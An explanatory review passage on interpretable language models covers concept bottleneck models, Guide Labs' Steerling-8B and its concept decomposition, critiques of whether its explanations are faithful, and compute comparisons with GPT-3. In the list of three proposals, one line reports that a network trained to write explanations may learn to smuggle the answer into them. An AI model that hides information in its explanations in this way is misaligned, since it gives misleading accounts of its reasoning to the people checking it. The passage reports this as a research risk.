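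Concept models are easier to build where experts already have suitable labels. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) describes models of protein sequences that have up to 3 billion parameters and over 700 concepts, and that predict about as well as ordinary models. Everyday language has no ready-made list of concepts. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a bottleneck may discard useful information that its concepts don't cover.

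### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs has tried to solve this problem for general text with an 8-billion-parameter model. According to the company's February announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model can trace any token it writes to the prompt, to concepts people understand, and to its training data.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain how. They compiled over 33,000 concepts and used software to label more than a trillion tokens of training text with them. Just before the model chooses a word, it splits its activations h into three parts:

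h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of the named concepts, u is a weighted sum of unnamed concepts that the model learned on its own, and ε is the remainder. There are three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones. Because the output layer is linear, anyone with access to the model can calculate exactly how much each concept adds to the score of each possible word.

Like the error terms in circuit tracing, ε makes the sum correct by definition. During training, the researchers sometimes removed ε to discourage the model from relying on it. They considered removing it permanently, but the loss of ability was too large.

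They report that concepts account for 87.6% of the contributions to the model's word scores, but this figure combines named and unnamed concepts. For example, if named concepts contributed 1 point to a word's score, unnamed concepts 6 and the remainder 1, the figure would be 87.5%, even though named concepts contributed only an eighth of the total.

The names are fairly accurate. A language model rated how well each concept's name matched the words the concept promotes, giving an average of 3.77 out of 5. The researchers also tested an earlier version of Steerling by trying to artificially activate 72 random concepts. This made the text express the concept slightly more strongly than naming it in the prompt did (1.07 against 0.91 out of 2), but the text's quality was much lower (0.97 against 1.59). About a third of the concepts, mainly rarer ones, never became active, however strongly the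 researchers tried to activate them. The researchers attribute this to the lack of such interventions in training, and added some at a later stage.

The pseudonymous critic simulus objects in *simulus shortform* that the model could look interpretable without the named concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The concepts do have an effect at the last step, where changing a concept's score changes the word scores by a known amount. The objection is stronger for the earlier layers, which are an ordinary black box. Those layers might determine the word "goalkeeper" first and then activate "football" because it goes with that word, so the concept would be part of the final sum but not the reason for the choice. The definition of inherent interpretability in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* allows for this, because it covers only specified questions about the model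 and not every neuron.

The claim about training data is weaker than it sounds, because Steerling finds training texts that resemble its output. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues say this is not a faithful or causal account of the texts' influence. A retrieved text may have made no difference to the model. They mention PRISM, another 2026 system, which instead looks up training examples through a layer of learned prototypes.

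The developers report that Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. This comparison doesn't show how much the concepts reduce performance, because the models also differ in their data and training. The developers therefore trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, and found that the reduction didn't grow with scale. That is plausible, since the layer makes up about 89% of a 10-million-parameter model and only 4% of Steerling. But the models compared are much smaller than the ones most people use.

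### Training a model so that its explanations can be tested

Andreas Madsen, one of Steerling's developers, had earlier argued against both sides of the dispute in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that researchers repeatedly propose post-hoc explanation methods that others then debunk, and that supposedly interpretable networks usually have one readable part surrounded by black boxes. One example is a network that answers questions by running a short program such as "find, filter, take the largest number". People can read the program, but each command is itself a neural network that may not do what its name suggests.

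They suggest three alternatives:

- Developers could train a model so that a chosen explanation method becomes faithful to it. This can backfire if a second network writes the explanations, because it may learn to smuggle the answer into them.
- They could train a model so that anyone can measure how faithful an explanation is.
- They could train a model to explain itself. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues consider this dangerous for now, because they know of no way to make such explanations faithful.

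The second proposal addresses a weakness in testing an explanation by deleting the features it marks as important. When a researcher deletes a word, an ordinary model may react to the unfamiliar gap instead of the loss of the word. If developers hide random words during training, the model becomes used to gaps and the test is more trustworthy. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues cite successful examples with the small language models RoBERTa and GPT-2. A program can then search for the explanation that scores best on the test. The test shows which words affect the output, but not the steps the model takes to produce it.

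Steerling applies this idea to a much larger model, which learned to write by filling in hidden words. Its developers use this training to explain which words of a prompt mattered, but they calculate the scores with Integrated Gradients, which averages over blends of the hidden and real versions of each word. Training included both versions but not the blends. Bilodeau and colleagues' finding that this method can be no better than guessing also remains a concern. Hiding a word and running the model again would test more directly whether that word mattered.

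### How far these models are from the frontier

Training Steerling took about 7.6 × 10²² arithmetic operations, roughly a quarter of the estimate for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3.2 × 10²³ operations at the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, over a hundred times as many as Steerling's.

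Sparse transformers are much further behind. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues hoped to build a series of them up to the level of GPT-3. If a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one, training one to match GPT-3 would take between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ operations. This would produce a more readable version of a model from 2020, and generating each word would also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation.
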